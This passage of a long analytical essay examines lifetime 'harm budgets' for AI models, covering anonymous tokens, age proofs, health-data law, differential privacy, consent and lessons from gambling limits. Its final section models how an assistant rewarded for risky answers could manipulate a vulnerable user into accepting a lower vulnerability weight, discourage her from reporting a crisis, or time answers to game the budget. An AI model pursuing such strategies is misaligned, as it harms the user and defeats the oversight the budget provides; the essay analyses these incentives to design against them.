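The operator would sign a token worth 100 units for Hanna's phone. Before the assistant gave an answer that used 2 units, the phone would prove that its token held at least 2 and reveal the token's random serial number. The operator would check that nobody had used that number before, then sign a new token for the remainder without learning how much remained. The operator could also return some of the spent units. In an example from the draft, a user with 100 credits spends 30, gets 10 back and has 80 left. An assistant could similarly set aside the most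 units an answer might use and return any left over.

Forward revaluation works well with this system because the operator only has to charge 2 units instead of 1 during a crisis. Full revaluation doesn't work well because it requires recounting the total, which the operator can't see.

Even with the protocol, the operator sees each amount, so a charge of 2 where others are charged 1 suggests that some user is in crisis. Schlesinger and Katz warn that timing and network addresses can link charges to each other. If Hanna logs in before she talks to the assistant, the operator still knows whose answer it is charging for. She could also lose her phone, and with it the record of what she has left. If the operator then replaced the token with a full one, her earlier charges would no longer count.

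### Four ways to learn of a change

All the rules except carry-over require the operator to learn that something has changed. It can learn this in four ways, which differ in what it must store and which users they miss.

| How the operator learns | What it stores | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The person says so | A weight and an end date | People who won't say, or who don't recognise the change |
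| A third party vouches for one fact | That fact, such as "18 or over" | Changes nobody can vouch for |
| The assistant infers it during a conversation | Nothing afterwards | Signs spread over several conversations |
| The assistant keeps short notes that expire | The notes, for a limited time | Signs the notes don't cover |

The operator can collect very little when users report a change themselves. Hanna could ask the assistant to be more careful about drugs for three months without giving a reason, much as a radiation worker chooses whether to declare a pregnancy. The operator would store the subject, the weight and the date without needing to know about the divorce.

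Inferring that a user is vulnerable can do a lot of good even if the system discards the inference when the conversation ends. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that its updates had improved ChatGPT's safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. But if Hanna talks about wanting to die on Monday and asks about opioid doses in a new conversation on Tuesday, the system may take the second question to be about her work.

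OpenAI's safety summaries are short notes for ChatGPT on earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or danger to others. OpenAI says they are not a general memory for personalising replies. In tests that spanned several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

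OpenAI ran these tests itself, on conversations it designed to be difficult, and its announcement doesn't give the starting rates. If 39% is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 20% to 28%. Over more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note matters more in a harm budget than in a single reply because it could leave the wrong weight in place for weeks. OpenAI doesn't state how long it keeps the notes or whether users can read and correct them.

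The scope leaves out most changes in Hanna's life, such as a divorce, a debt or a month without sleep, unless they come with signs of danger. Widening it would catch more of these changes but bring the notes closer to the archive that Dorri and Zwick fear. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and computer security, where the main purpose would be to protect other people from the user. The operator of a harm budget should keep notes of that kind separate from those meant to protect Hanna, or she may reasonably wonder whether the system is monitoring her rather than looking after her.

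### Proving an age without a name

Reaching adulthood is the easiest change for a third party to confirm, and phone makers already offer a way to do it. Apple introduced its version in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *Declared Age Range*. An app specifies up to three ages, and the phone returns a range such as 13 to 15, never a date of birth. Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy* explains that users can share the range always, never or app by app, except where the law requires Apple to share it. Once an app has the range, the developer can link it to anything else they know about the user.

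Even an age range can reveal a user's birthday if it changes on the day. To prevent this, Apple's *Deliver age-appropriate experiences in your app* describes giving the app a new range only on the anniversary of the day the user first shared one. Suppose Hanna first shares her range on 10 January, when she is 17, and turns 18 on 20 January. The app will treat her as a minor for almost another year unless she chooses to share her range again, which would give it a clue to her birthday. At ten risky answers a year, with a weight of 2 for minors and 1 for adults, the delay could use up about 10 extra units of her budget.

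Google's system updates the age range two to eight weeks after a birthday. Google began returning ages in Brazil in March 2026, and later in Texas for accounts created after 28 May, according to its *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)*. Android Authority's *Google Play's got a new system for letting apps deliver age-appropriate experiences* (2026) reported in July that Google was preparing a global launch. In some American states, Google can mark an age as verified, for instance by an identity document, a credit card or a face scan. In Brazil it passes on only the age people declare, and Apple's adult users also state their own age. A 16-year-old who gave a false date of birth when she set up her phone could therefore pass as an adult.

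The European Commission's design requires better proof of age and reveals less about the user. A trusted provider checks a person's age and gives her phone a batch of signed proofs. The Commission's *Threat Model* recommends batches of 30 that last at most three months. Where possible, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A website receives proof that the user is over 18 but not her name or date of birth, and the proofs don't reveal to two websites that they have dealt with the same person. According to the Commission, the provider doesn't learn where she uses the proofs either. The Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* reports that seven countries, including France, Italy and Ireland, are piloting the design in 2026.

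Such a proof shows that an adult passed the check, but a child may still use the account. The European Commission acknowledges that an adult can pass a check for a child sitting beside them, that a child may know the PIN on a parent's phone, and that an adult can load proofs onto a child's phone. It rejected continuous face scans as too great an invasion of privacy.

The proofs also contain only a statement about age. A nursing register could in principle use the same method to confirm that Hanna is a nurse without revealing her name, but no one certifies that a person is short of sleep.

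### When a guess counts as health data

European Union law gives health data special protection, and a company usually needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use them. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024) concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a customer's name, address and order are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer will probably, but not certainly, be the one to take it. The seller therefore needs explicit consent. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the court ruled in a case about Meta that data can be sensitive whatever the company intended and even if what they reveal is inaccurate.

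By this reasoning, an estimate that Hanna has a 12% chance of being suicidal is probably health data, even if she isn't suicidal. Calling it a vulnerability weight wouldn't change that if the operator could infer her state of mind from it. A weight that users can receive for many reasons, such as bereavement or tax debt, reveals less, which is a good reason to store the number without the cause. Neither case concerned a chatbot, so how a court would treat a weight is uncertain. The European Commission's final proposal left out a draft change to the EU's treatment of sensitive data, according to *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025).

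The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010* explicitly defines health data to include information that a company infers from other data, for example by machine learning, and uses to link a consumer to a health condition. The state's Attorney General gives the example of a retailer that used shoppers' purchases to score how likely they were to be pregnant.

The EU's list of specially protected data does not include debt, loneliness or divorce, although its ordinary data protection rules still apply to them. An operator could therefore need explicit consent to record that Hanna is depressed but not that she is broke, even if the second fact would be more useful to someone who wanted to exploit her.

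Deleting a user's data under the EU's right to erasure could also reset her harm budget. Suppose Hanna asks the operator to delete her data after the assistant has charged 70 units of her 100-unit budget. If the operator deletes the balance too, she gets another 100 units, and the total harm could reach 170. The operator could delete everything else and ask to keep the balance, explaining what it is for. If she still wants it deleted, erasure has the same effect as a fresh start.

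### Adding noise to the score

*Differential privacy* makes it possible to watch for a change while hiding individual observations, by adding random noise so that the output reveals little about any one piece of data. *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) applies this to CUSUM, the running score used to detect a change in Hanna's night-time messages. The method adds fresh noise to the score at every step and adds noise to the threshold once.

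The strength of the protection depends on a number, ε. If one week in Hanna's record were different, the probability of an alarm in any given week could change by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. The typical size of the noise is 2Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one observation can change the score. For Hanna's messages, Δ is 1.39 + 0.41, or about 1.8.

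Xie and Zhang prove that when false alarms are rare, the noise lengthens the detection delay by only a tiny fraction if ε is at least 2Δ, or about 3.6 here. But that protects the user only weakly, because one late night could still make an alarm e^3.6, or about 36, times as likely. Setting ε to 1 lowers that factor to 2.7 but makes their upper limit on the delay 3.6 times as long. At that ratio, detection with a threshold of 3 would take about eight months instead of nine and a half weeks. This estimate is rough, because their formula gives only an upper limit and nobody knows whether a better method could beat it.

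Even then, the guarantee covers one week at a time. If a crisis changes ten weeks of Hanna's record, the permitted factor is e^10, or about 22,000, so the noise may hide a particular late night but not the crisis. The assistant has to act on the alarm, so noise that hid the crisis would make the alarm useless.

The operator also still has the raw data in this version. *Locally private online change point detection* (2021) studies a stricter arrangement, in which noise is added to the data before the analyst receives them. In the simplest case, Hanna's phone would report each week whether she had written at night, but give the wrong answer at random 27% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of 1. After a change, the score would rise by an average of 0.042 a week instead of 0.31, and detection would take about seven times as long. It would be simpler to run the whole detector on her phone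 and send nothing until it raises an alarm.

Noise is more useful for finding changes that affect many people at once. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy*, add up the scores from many sources to detect when some of them change at the same time. They tested the method on internet-connected devices infected with malicious software, not on people. An operator might use a similar method to notice that a new version of its assistant was keeping thousands of users awake, without singling any of them out.

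### Second accounts and people who say nothing

A small record makes a budget easier to evade. If Hanna opens a second account, she gets another 100 units, and she could use the European age proofs to confirm on both accounts that she is an adult without revealing that they belong to the same person. She may have an innocent reason, such as wanting to keep conversations about her divorce separate from her work questions. Budgets may therefore give the least protection to people with a lot to hide.

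Companies sometimes link a person's accounts. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that when it bans someone for a serious offence, it may also ban their other accounts and try to detect new ones. To enforce a harm budget in the same way, an operator would have to link each user's accounts, even if the user had done nothing wrong, and keep the links for life. That seems very intrusive for a measure meant to protect people from an assistant.

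Releasing the budget gradually would limit the harm from second accounts without identifying anyone. If an operator releases 100 units evenly over 20 years, each account gets 5 units in its first year. A second account that Hanna uses for a year then adds at most 5 units of harm instead of 100. Those 5 units would still cover two proper answers, at 2.5 units each, on a night when she has nobody to call. But a new user with a long illness would soon run out.

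Some users who keep one account will not mention a crisis, and their habits may not reveal it. If a crisis doubles the harm of each risky answer from one unit to two, and the user gets three such answers a week for three months, the record will understate the harm by about 39 units. The operator can allow for some of this by holding back part of every user's budget, which requires no information about any particular user.

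## Can people consent to revise their own budget?

Hanna, at 29, might ask for a change herself. At two in the morning, she tells the assistant that she is a nurse, is tired of its caution about drugs, and wants her harm budget raised from 100 units to 200. The operator now knows what she wants, but it still has to decide whether her request is enough to justify raising the budget.

Doctors usually treat consent as valid if a patient understands what she is agreeing to, has the mental capacity to decide, and is free from pressure. These conditions are harder to meet for a lifetime harm budget than for an operation.

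### Understanding the limit

A deposit limit, which caps how much a gambler can pay into an online account in a day, week or month, is probably the closest familiar thing to a harm budget. The Gambling Commission's *Exploring consumer journeys using deposit limits* (2025) reports a survey that tested whether British gamblers understood such limits. In the survey's example, Jane has a limit of £200 a month, pays in £100 and later withdraws £50. Under a gross limit, withdrawals don't count, so she can pay in another £100. Only 46% of respondents worked this out. Under a net limit, which subtracts withdrawals from deposits, she can pay in another £150, and 43% of a second group got that right. Nearly half of those who gave an answer were at least 75% sure of it.

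A harm budget is like the gross limit in that a good conversation can't restore units. But it is much harder to understand, because Hanna can't see units of harm the way she can see pounds leave her account. If the operator asks her to approve "200 units at a weight of 2", she probably won't know what she has approved. The operator could instead tell her how many more answers of a certain kind she would get, and what a bad one might do to her.

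She may also be under pressure that nobody intended. If the assistant has used up her budget and won't talk about the divorce unless she accepts a larger one, she has to choose between more harm and a night alone. The assistant should be able to use its reserve to support her without asking her to raise the budget, so that she can decide whether to raise it when nothing urgent depends on her answer. Other people might also pressure her, such as a husband who pushes her to lower the budget for divorce law because he doesn't want her to learn about it.

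### Capacity for one decision at one time

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, defines capacity as the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of their mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. Retaining the information briefly is enough. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding.

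According to the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person can lack capacity for one matter but not another, and the loss can be partial, temporary or fluctuating. Hanna might be able to decide about her tax return tonight but not about advice on opioids, and by lunchtime tomorrow she might be able to decide about both. Her ability to weigh information is probably most at risk. She could repeat the dangers of a higher budget word for word and still give them no weight, because she no longer expects to be alive next year.

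The Act also makes it hard to overrule her. In legal proceedings, someone must show that she more likely than not lacks capacity, and they can't do so merely by pointing to her age, her condition or an aspect of her behaviour. A divorce is not an impairment of the mind, although severe depression following it may be. Hanna would probably have capacity for most of her crisis, even while an answer about opioids did her seven times its usual harm.

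Philosophers disagree about whether a riskier choice should require more capacity. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that it should. On their view, a patient may be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Hanna could likewise be competent to lower her budget but not to raise it at the same moment. The bioethicist Mark Wicclair objected in 1991 to tying the standard of capacity to risk. Hanna's ability to understand and weigh a choice does not shrink because the choice is dangerous, and a standard that rises with the danger makes it easy to call people incompetent whenever others dislike their choice. A more cautious version of the idea avoids this objection by keeping the required ability the same but asking the operator to be surer that Hanna has it when a mistake would be worse.

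Even that is difficult in practice, because a crisis can raise the stakes and weaken Hanna's capacity at the same time. The operator then has the most reason to check her capacity, but the check is least likely to reassure it. At two in the morning, only the assistant is there to observe her condition.

### Free choice, safeguards or a floor

One view is that an adult may set any budget she likes for harm to herself. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to coerce her. His argument is especially strong here because the budget exists for Hanna's sake, and a low one keeps frank answers from her. She knows better than the operator how much she values honesty about sex, debt or medicine and how well she copes with a bad answer. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, likewise, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show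 that someone is unable to decide.

Hanna's consent covers only harm to herself. Nobody can consent on behalf of a third party, so raising her budget doesn't permit the assistant to endanger her patients or help her read her husband's private messages. Proof that she is a nurse may show that she understands an answer, but it doesn't change who else the answer could hurt.

The biggest weakness in the argument for free choice is that Hanna would be agreeing to so much at once. A patient who consents to surgery agrees to a known procedure on a known date, whereas a lifetime budget of 200 units covers unspecified harms over decades. Hanna's consent would mean more if it covered one subject for one year.

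On another view, people may tighten the budget freely but loosen it only with safeguards, such as a *cooling-off period*, a delay between the request and the change. The main argument is that loosening by mistake is harder to undo. If Hanna lowers the budget on impulse, she loses some answers for a few days and can ask for them back, but if she raises it on impulse, the harm may come before she changes her mind. A delay that applies to every user also requires no finding about Hanna's capacity. Alarms that are right 12% of the time couldn't support a finding that she more likely than not lacks it.

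Tightening the budget can also be dangerous. On a night when she despises herself, Hanna might cut hers to zero and lose the conversation that would have kept her company. Refusing her did twice as much harm as answering when she had nobody to call. A reduction should therefore apply immediately to risky information but leave the reserve for support available.

The strictest view is that no one can waive a certain minimum of protection, so a harm budget must have a maximum that the user cannot raise. Even Mill held that a man could not sell himself into slavery, because he would give up the freedom that justified letting him choose. An answer that helped to end Hanna's life would likewise end her ability to choose. A fixed maximum also means that nobody can pressure her into raising it, because she has no power to do so.

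But the same floor of protection has to suit everyone. A harm limit low enough to protect someone in despair could keep a dying patient from getting plain answers, even if she has thought carefully about what she wants to know. This is a reason to keep the floor narrow, for instance by limiting the harm of any single answer about a few lethal subjects, and to leave the total budget open to revision with safeguards.

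### Quick to lower, slow to raise

Gambling regulators have already written the safeguards into law. The Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* sets out the British rules in force since 30 September 2026. When a customer lowers a limit, the company must apply the change immediately unless a technical failure prevents it. When a customer asks to raise a limit, the company must wait at least 24 hours and then ask for confirmation, and the old limit stays in place unless the customer confirms.

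The European Commission recommends that online gamblers be able to lower their limits immediately but wait 24 hours to raise them. Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues compared the laws of 30 European countries in *Limit-setting in online gambling* (2025). Laws in 27 of the countries provide for some kind of limit, and seven countries set a maximum that customers can't simply choose to exceed. Germany, for example, caps deposits at €1,000 a month across all its licensed operators, so customers can't get around the cap by opening an account with another one. Limits in the other countries apply to each operator separately, except where a state monopoly runs online gambling.

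Such limits reduce losses only if people set meaningful ones and keep to them. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) randomly assigned new customers of a Finnish gambling company to four groups. Three groups were prompted to set a limit, each at a different moment, and the fourth saw no prompt. For 90 days, the researchers followed the 4,328 customers who mainly played slot machines.

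| When the prompt appeared | Customers who set a limit | Limit-setters who later raised or removed it |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 6.5% | 40.6% |
| At registration | 45.0% | 31.4% |
| Before the first deposit | 38.8% | 29.2% |
| After the first deposit | 21.9% | 39.0% |

The prompts greatly increased the number of limits set but had no detectable effect on how much people lost. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the customers who most needed a limit didn't set one, set it too high, or loosened it. About a third of those who had set a limit loosened it, even though doing so took seven days at this company. The trial tested prompts, so it can't show whether a sensible limit would have reduced losses.

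People who loosened their limits also lost more than those who kept them. A request to loosen a limit can therefore be a warning sign, so when Hanna asks for a higher budget, the assistant has good reason to ask how she is.

Reminding people of their own reasons for setting a limit did no better. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, invited about 24,000 customers of the betting company bet365 to set a limit. It asked some of them to write down why they were setting it, or to write advice to another player, and later sent their words back to them. This made no difference to deposits over the next 30 days, and fewer people set a limit when they had to write something first. Only 861 customers set one, so the trial could have missed a small effect. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Financial institutions as harm reducers* (2026) describes a later trial with bank customers,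 in which messages promoting limits and blocks also had no statistically significant effect, although deposits fell slightly.

Gamblers who choose their own deposit limits often set them too high to ever stop them. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, about one British gambling account in five uses a deposit limit, and more than a third of those limits are above £50,000. If an operator let its users choose any harm budget, many might likewise choose one too large to restrict the agent.

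Limits look more effective in some observational comparisons. Heirene and Gainsbury (2021), in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, found that customers who set limits reduced their losses compared with those who didn't. But the customers who chose to set limits may have been about to cut down anyway. Marionneau and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which people with limits they couldn't exceed reduced their spending more than people whose limits only warned them.

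The largest fall in losses followed a change in Dutch law, described in the Netherlands Gambling Authority's *Measurement of effects on online gambling* (2026). Since October 2024, players have had to contact the gambling company if they want a deposit limit above €350 a month, or €150 if they are under 24. The regulator also expects companies to block further deposits once a player's net deposits pass €700 in a month (€300 for young adults), unless the player can evidently afford more. The share of new players who set limits above the threshold fell from the vast majority to less than half. The average monthly loss per account fell from €116 to €81, and the share of accounts losing more than €1,000 a month fell from 3.9% to 0.9%.

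The fall in losses per account probably overstates what the duty to contact the company achieved. There was no control group, and the blocks on further deposits began at the same time. The number of active accounts also grew, so the companies' total revenue from players fell by only 16%, about half the fall in losses per account. Searches for illegal gambling sites rose by 23%, and Hanna could similarly get around a harm budget by taking her question to an assistant that doesn't keep one. Still, requiring people to contact someone and blocking them at a fixed point seem more promising than sending them reminders.

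### How much a day's wait can do

A person can also wait out a delay on changing a limit. In the interview study *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences*, a gambler in treatment describes setting a limit with good intentions, then waiting and changing it back.

Suppose Hanna's crisis lasts 30 nights, and each night she has a 30% chance of wanting the higher budget. Without a delay, she would almost certainly get it. With a 24-hour delay and a confirmation, she would have to want it two nights in a row. If the nights were independent, she would still have an 89% chance of doing so at least once that month. The delay gives her time to reconsider each request, but it doesn't stop her from trying again.

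A small change to the rule would help much more. If she had to wait a month after letting a request lapse before making another, the chance would fall to 30%, because she would get only one attempt during the crisis. Both figures would be higher if her bad nights came in clusters, as they probably would. The drawback is that a user who forgot to confirm a sensible request would also have to wait a month to make it again.

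The right delay also depends on how long the user's difficulties are likely to last. A day is longer than most of the suicidal episodes that Coppersmith and colleagues measured, but much shorter than a divorce. For most subjects a day seems reasonable, since a long delay for everyone would treat ordinary adults as if they couldn't be trusted. For drugs and other lethal subjects, the operator could wait until the crisis weight has lapsed.

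When a ChatGPT user turns 18, OpenAI turns off the teenage protections by default, so the limits loosen even if the user says nothing. A gambling company leaves a customer's limit in place unless the customer asks to change it. For break reminders and similar safeguards, ChatGPT could instead ask users on the day they turn 18 which ones they want to keep.

### Consent given in advance

If Hanna's judgment may be poor during a crisis, she could decide beforehand. Psychiatry has a tool for this, the *self-binding directive*, an instruction meant to override a person's later wishes in a state she has foreseen. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A person with bipolar disorder might write that if she stops sleeping and starts giving away her savings, doctors should admit her to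 hospital even if she refuses.

The Netherlands is one of the few countries with a law on self-binding directives. Its first law dates from 2008 and the current one from 2020. Under the current law, as Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, the person must be at least 16 and write the directive with the professional who treats her, and an independent doctor must confirm that she has capacity. The directive must specify the circumstances that trigger compulsory treatment, the treatment itself, its maximum length and when it must stop. Germany makes advance directives binding, but doctors there can treat someone against her present wishes only under the ordinary criteria for involuntary treatment. England and Wales have no specific law, although the professionals who decide on an admission can take a directive into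 account.

The same headings would suit a harm budget. At 28, when she is well, Hanna could write that if she reports a week without proper sleep, the assistant should double the weight for questions about drugs, ignore any request to undo this for two weeks, and keep talking to her about everything else. The change would end within three months.

Many people who might need such directives seem to want them. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey of 932 people with the condition. Of these, 77% said it was a good idea for an advance plan to bind them even if they disagreed with it while ill, 10% said it was not, and 13% were undecided. Among the supporters whose explanations were analysed, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking. Among the opponents, 40% thought that their views when ill were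 still valid.

Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and they may have been unusually interested in planning ahead. They also knew from experience what they were planning for. Of those who explained their answers, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and a third had been there against their will. Hanna has never had a crisis, so she would have to guess what hers would look like and what would help.

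Planning is much less common than this support would suggest. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier report on the same survey, found that 88% of respondents wanted to plan their care before losing capacity, but 64% had not done so. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven Dutch patients who had a directive and 13 professionals. The interviewees valued getting help before the patient became dangerous enough for ordinary compulsory treatment. Some thought a directive could even prevent compulsion by reminding patients what they had wanted when well. But very few people in the Netherlands have a directive, partly because professionals don't know about them. Legal authorisation to act on one can also take more than four weeks.

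An assistant could act on Hanna's instruction the same evening, which is useful but removes the checks that make the Dutch process slow. Because most automatic alarms would be false, she should choose a trigger that she reports herself or that the assistant confirms by asking her. A mistake would also be much less serious than in psychiatry, because she would be denied some answers rather than locked in a ward. The procedure can therefore be lighter, but it should not be open-ended.

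### The earlier self and the later one

A directive raises the question of why Hanna's decision at 28 should override what she wants at 29. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin answered with the idea of *precedent autonomy*. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* explains this as the idea that what a person wanted when she was autonomous takes priority over what she wants when she is not.

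Dworkin's main example, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who can no longer follow a book but seems remarkably happy. Dworkin asks us to suppose that she had signed an instruction, while she was well, to refuse treatment for any other life-threatening illness. He distinguishes the pleasures of the moment from a person's convictions about what makes her whole life good. Margo still has those pleasures but can no longer form such convictions, so he concludes that doctors should follow the instruction she signed when she could, and let her die.

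The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that Margo's present enjoyment of her life should count for more than a directive she signed earlier. When Margo signed it, she may not have known how pleasant her life with dementia would be. Competent people change their minds as they learn what an illness is like, and holding Margo to the directive denies her that chance. Dresser also doubts that most people care about the overall shape of their lives as much as Dworkin supposes. If dementia destroys enough of someone's memory and character, the person who signed the directive may not be the same person who has to live or die with the result.

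Unlike Margo, Hanna will probably recover. Afterwards she can say whether she is glad that the assistant ignored her, and she can rewrite the instruction. Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of psychiatric patients later thought their involuntary treatment had been justified. The doubts about identity also look weaker when a crisis lasts a few months. Some people in the bipolar survey said they became a different person when ill, but they gave this as a reason to follow the directive.

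In another way, Hanna's case is harder for Dworkin. His principle gives the earlier self authority only if the later self has lost the ability to decide. If Hanna has capacity during her divorce, then by his principle she has simply changed her mind, as she is entitled to. Most people in the bipolar survey seemed to assume the same, since they treated impaired capacity as the reason to overrule them.

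So Hanna's instruction can't bar her for three months from loosening her budget if she is capable of making that decision. It could more plausibly lengthen the cooling-off period from the usual day to the two weeks she chose in advance, and she would still make the final decision. Dresser's point about changing one's mind is also a reason for such instructions to expire after a year or so unless the user renews them, so that a rule Hanna wrote at 16 about what she could bear to hear doesn't still govern her at 29.

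### A contact chosen before the crisis

The nearest thing in a current AI product is ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature for adults, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user names one adult, who must accept within a week for the feature to become active. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user it may notify the contact and offers ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, and OpenAI aims to complete these reviews in under an hour. If the staff agree the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason but no details of the chat.

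Naming a contact is consent in advance, but it doesn't bind the user, because she can remove the contact at any moment, even in a crisis. Hanna's example suggests that removal shouldn't be subject to the delay a gambling regulator might want here too. If she named her husband at 27 and is now afraid of him, she has to be able to remove him immediately. The operator can't tell from the request alone whether removing him would make her safer or less safe. It could take him off the list at once and ask whether she wants to name someone else.

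The contact has up to a week to accept, and a suicidal episode may pass in hours, so the feature is of little use to someone who first hears of it in a crisis. In September 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, checked whether ChatGPT told people about it. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told either, and when they asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, it replied that they might be thinking of another app. OpenAI said that the feature didn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company reported good adoption but gave no figures.

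In the sign-up process NPR describes, users are not asked for consent when it would be easiest to give, though NPR checked only a handful of accounts. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. In focus groups that the psychologist Ursula Whiteside helped to run, people with experience of suicidal thoughts had also asked to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which makes them reluctant to involve anyone. An operator that offers advance choices about a harm budget should therefore do so when the account opens and again from time to time.

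### When the agent explains the choice

ChatGPT's first answer to NPR also shows the risk of learning about a protection from the system it applies to. A user who believed that answer would have concluded that the feature didn't exist, and so couldn't have consented to it.

An explanation from the assistant might do more for informed consent than any printed notice, given how few gamblers could work out what was left of Jane's £200. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* doesn't count someone as unable to understand if she can follow an explanation suited to her circumstances, such as one in simple language or with visual aids. An assistant can give Hanna such an explanation at any hour, answer her questions and rephrase it as often as she likes.

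But Hanna can't easily check what the assistant tells her, and its explanation can shape her decision even if every sentence is true. The Behavioural Insights Team found that gamblers chose limits up to 46% lower when the menu didn't list preset amounts. An assistant chooses its examples, its tone and when to raise the subject, so it has far more influence than a menu, even if it has no reason to steer her. No study appears to measure how well people understand, or how freely they choose, when an AI agent explains a limit on its own conduct.

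Until there is one, the operator should separate the explanation from the consent. The assistant can help Hanna understand the options, but the options should come from a page that is the same for every user and that the assistant can't edit. Before she confirms, the page could ask her what would change, much as the survey asked about Jane. If she thinks a budget of 200 units means safer answers, she hasn't yet consented to it.

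## Could a revisable budget lead the agent to influence the person?

An assistant that explains Hanna's options to her may also benefit from her choice. Suppose 40 of the 100 units in her harm budget remain, and the assistant's training rewards it for every risky answer it gives, perhaps because users rate frank answers highly. Under forward revaluation, in which a new vulnerability weight applies only to future answers, a lower weight lets the assistant give more risky answers with the remaining units.

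### What the agent can gain

Suppose each answer uses 1 unit of the assistant's 40-unit harm budget, and the assistant uses 5 units persuading Hanna that she is tougher than she thinks. She then asks for a less protective classification, under which each answer uses half a unit. The remaining 35 units now allow 70 answers, whereas without the persuasion the assistant could have given 40. If Hanna is as vulnerable as before, each of those 70 answers still does 1 unit of harm, so the assistant does 75 units of harm while recording 40.

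If R is the remaining budget, p is the cost of persuading her, and the weight falls from 1 to w, persuasion pays when

(R − p) / w > R, which means p < R × (1 − w)

With 40 units left and a weight of one half, the assistant gains if persuasion succeeds and uses less than 20 units. An attempt that uses 5 units leaves the assistant better off on average if it works more than one time in seven.

Other moves can also pay:

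| What the agent does | Answers if it doesn't | Answers if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Spends 5 units persuading Hanna to accept a weight of one half | 40 | 70 |
| Steers her away from mentioning a crisis that would double the cost | 20 | 40 |
| Uses all its units just before the cost doubles | 20 | 40 |
| Saves all its units until the cost halves | 40 | 80 |

Moving an answer to a different time can help Hanna. If the answer really will do twice as much harm next month, she is better off getting it now. But an assistant that uses all 40 units before a crisis has none left during it, and may have to push risky subjects on her to use them up in time. Saving units can make a 17-year-old wait months for an answer she needs today.

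Carry-over removes these incentives because the weight never changes. Full revaluation strengthens the first incentive because it would halve the past charges too, so the same 5 units of persuasion would allow 135 further answers.

A lower weight also rewards the assistant for helping Hanna recover, which is desirable. But the assistant could usually earn the same reward more quickly by persuading her to say she is well.

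Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot with almost the same problem. At a concert, it gives wristbands to guests who are 18 or over and later serves drinks at the bar. It gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each drink it serves to someone without one. It also loses a point whenever it asks for identification, or when a human check, which happens 1% of the time, finds a mistake.

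When its score depends only on wristbands, the robot gives them to guests who look like adults. When drinks count too, its highest-scoring policy is to give everyone a wristband. This earns an average of 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to guests who look like adults. The random checks are too rare to change this.

No experiment appears to have tested an agent that could loosen its harm budget in this way, so the figures for Hanna are inferred from simple models like this one. The agent doesn't have to scheme for them to hold, because training that rewards the number of answers will reinforce whatever kinds of reply happen to lead to more answers.

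### When the agent changes the person

The robot only changes a label, but a chatbot can also change what its user wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). An ordinary decision process has one reward function. In a DR-MDP, the person has a cognitive state θ at each step, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and

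R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

is how they would rate that step in state θ. The agent's action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ. One action can therefore have several ratings, and the model leaves open which of them should count.

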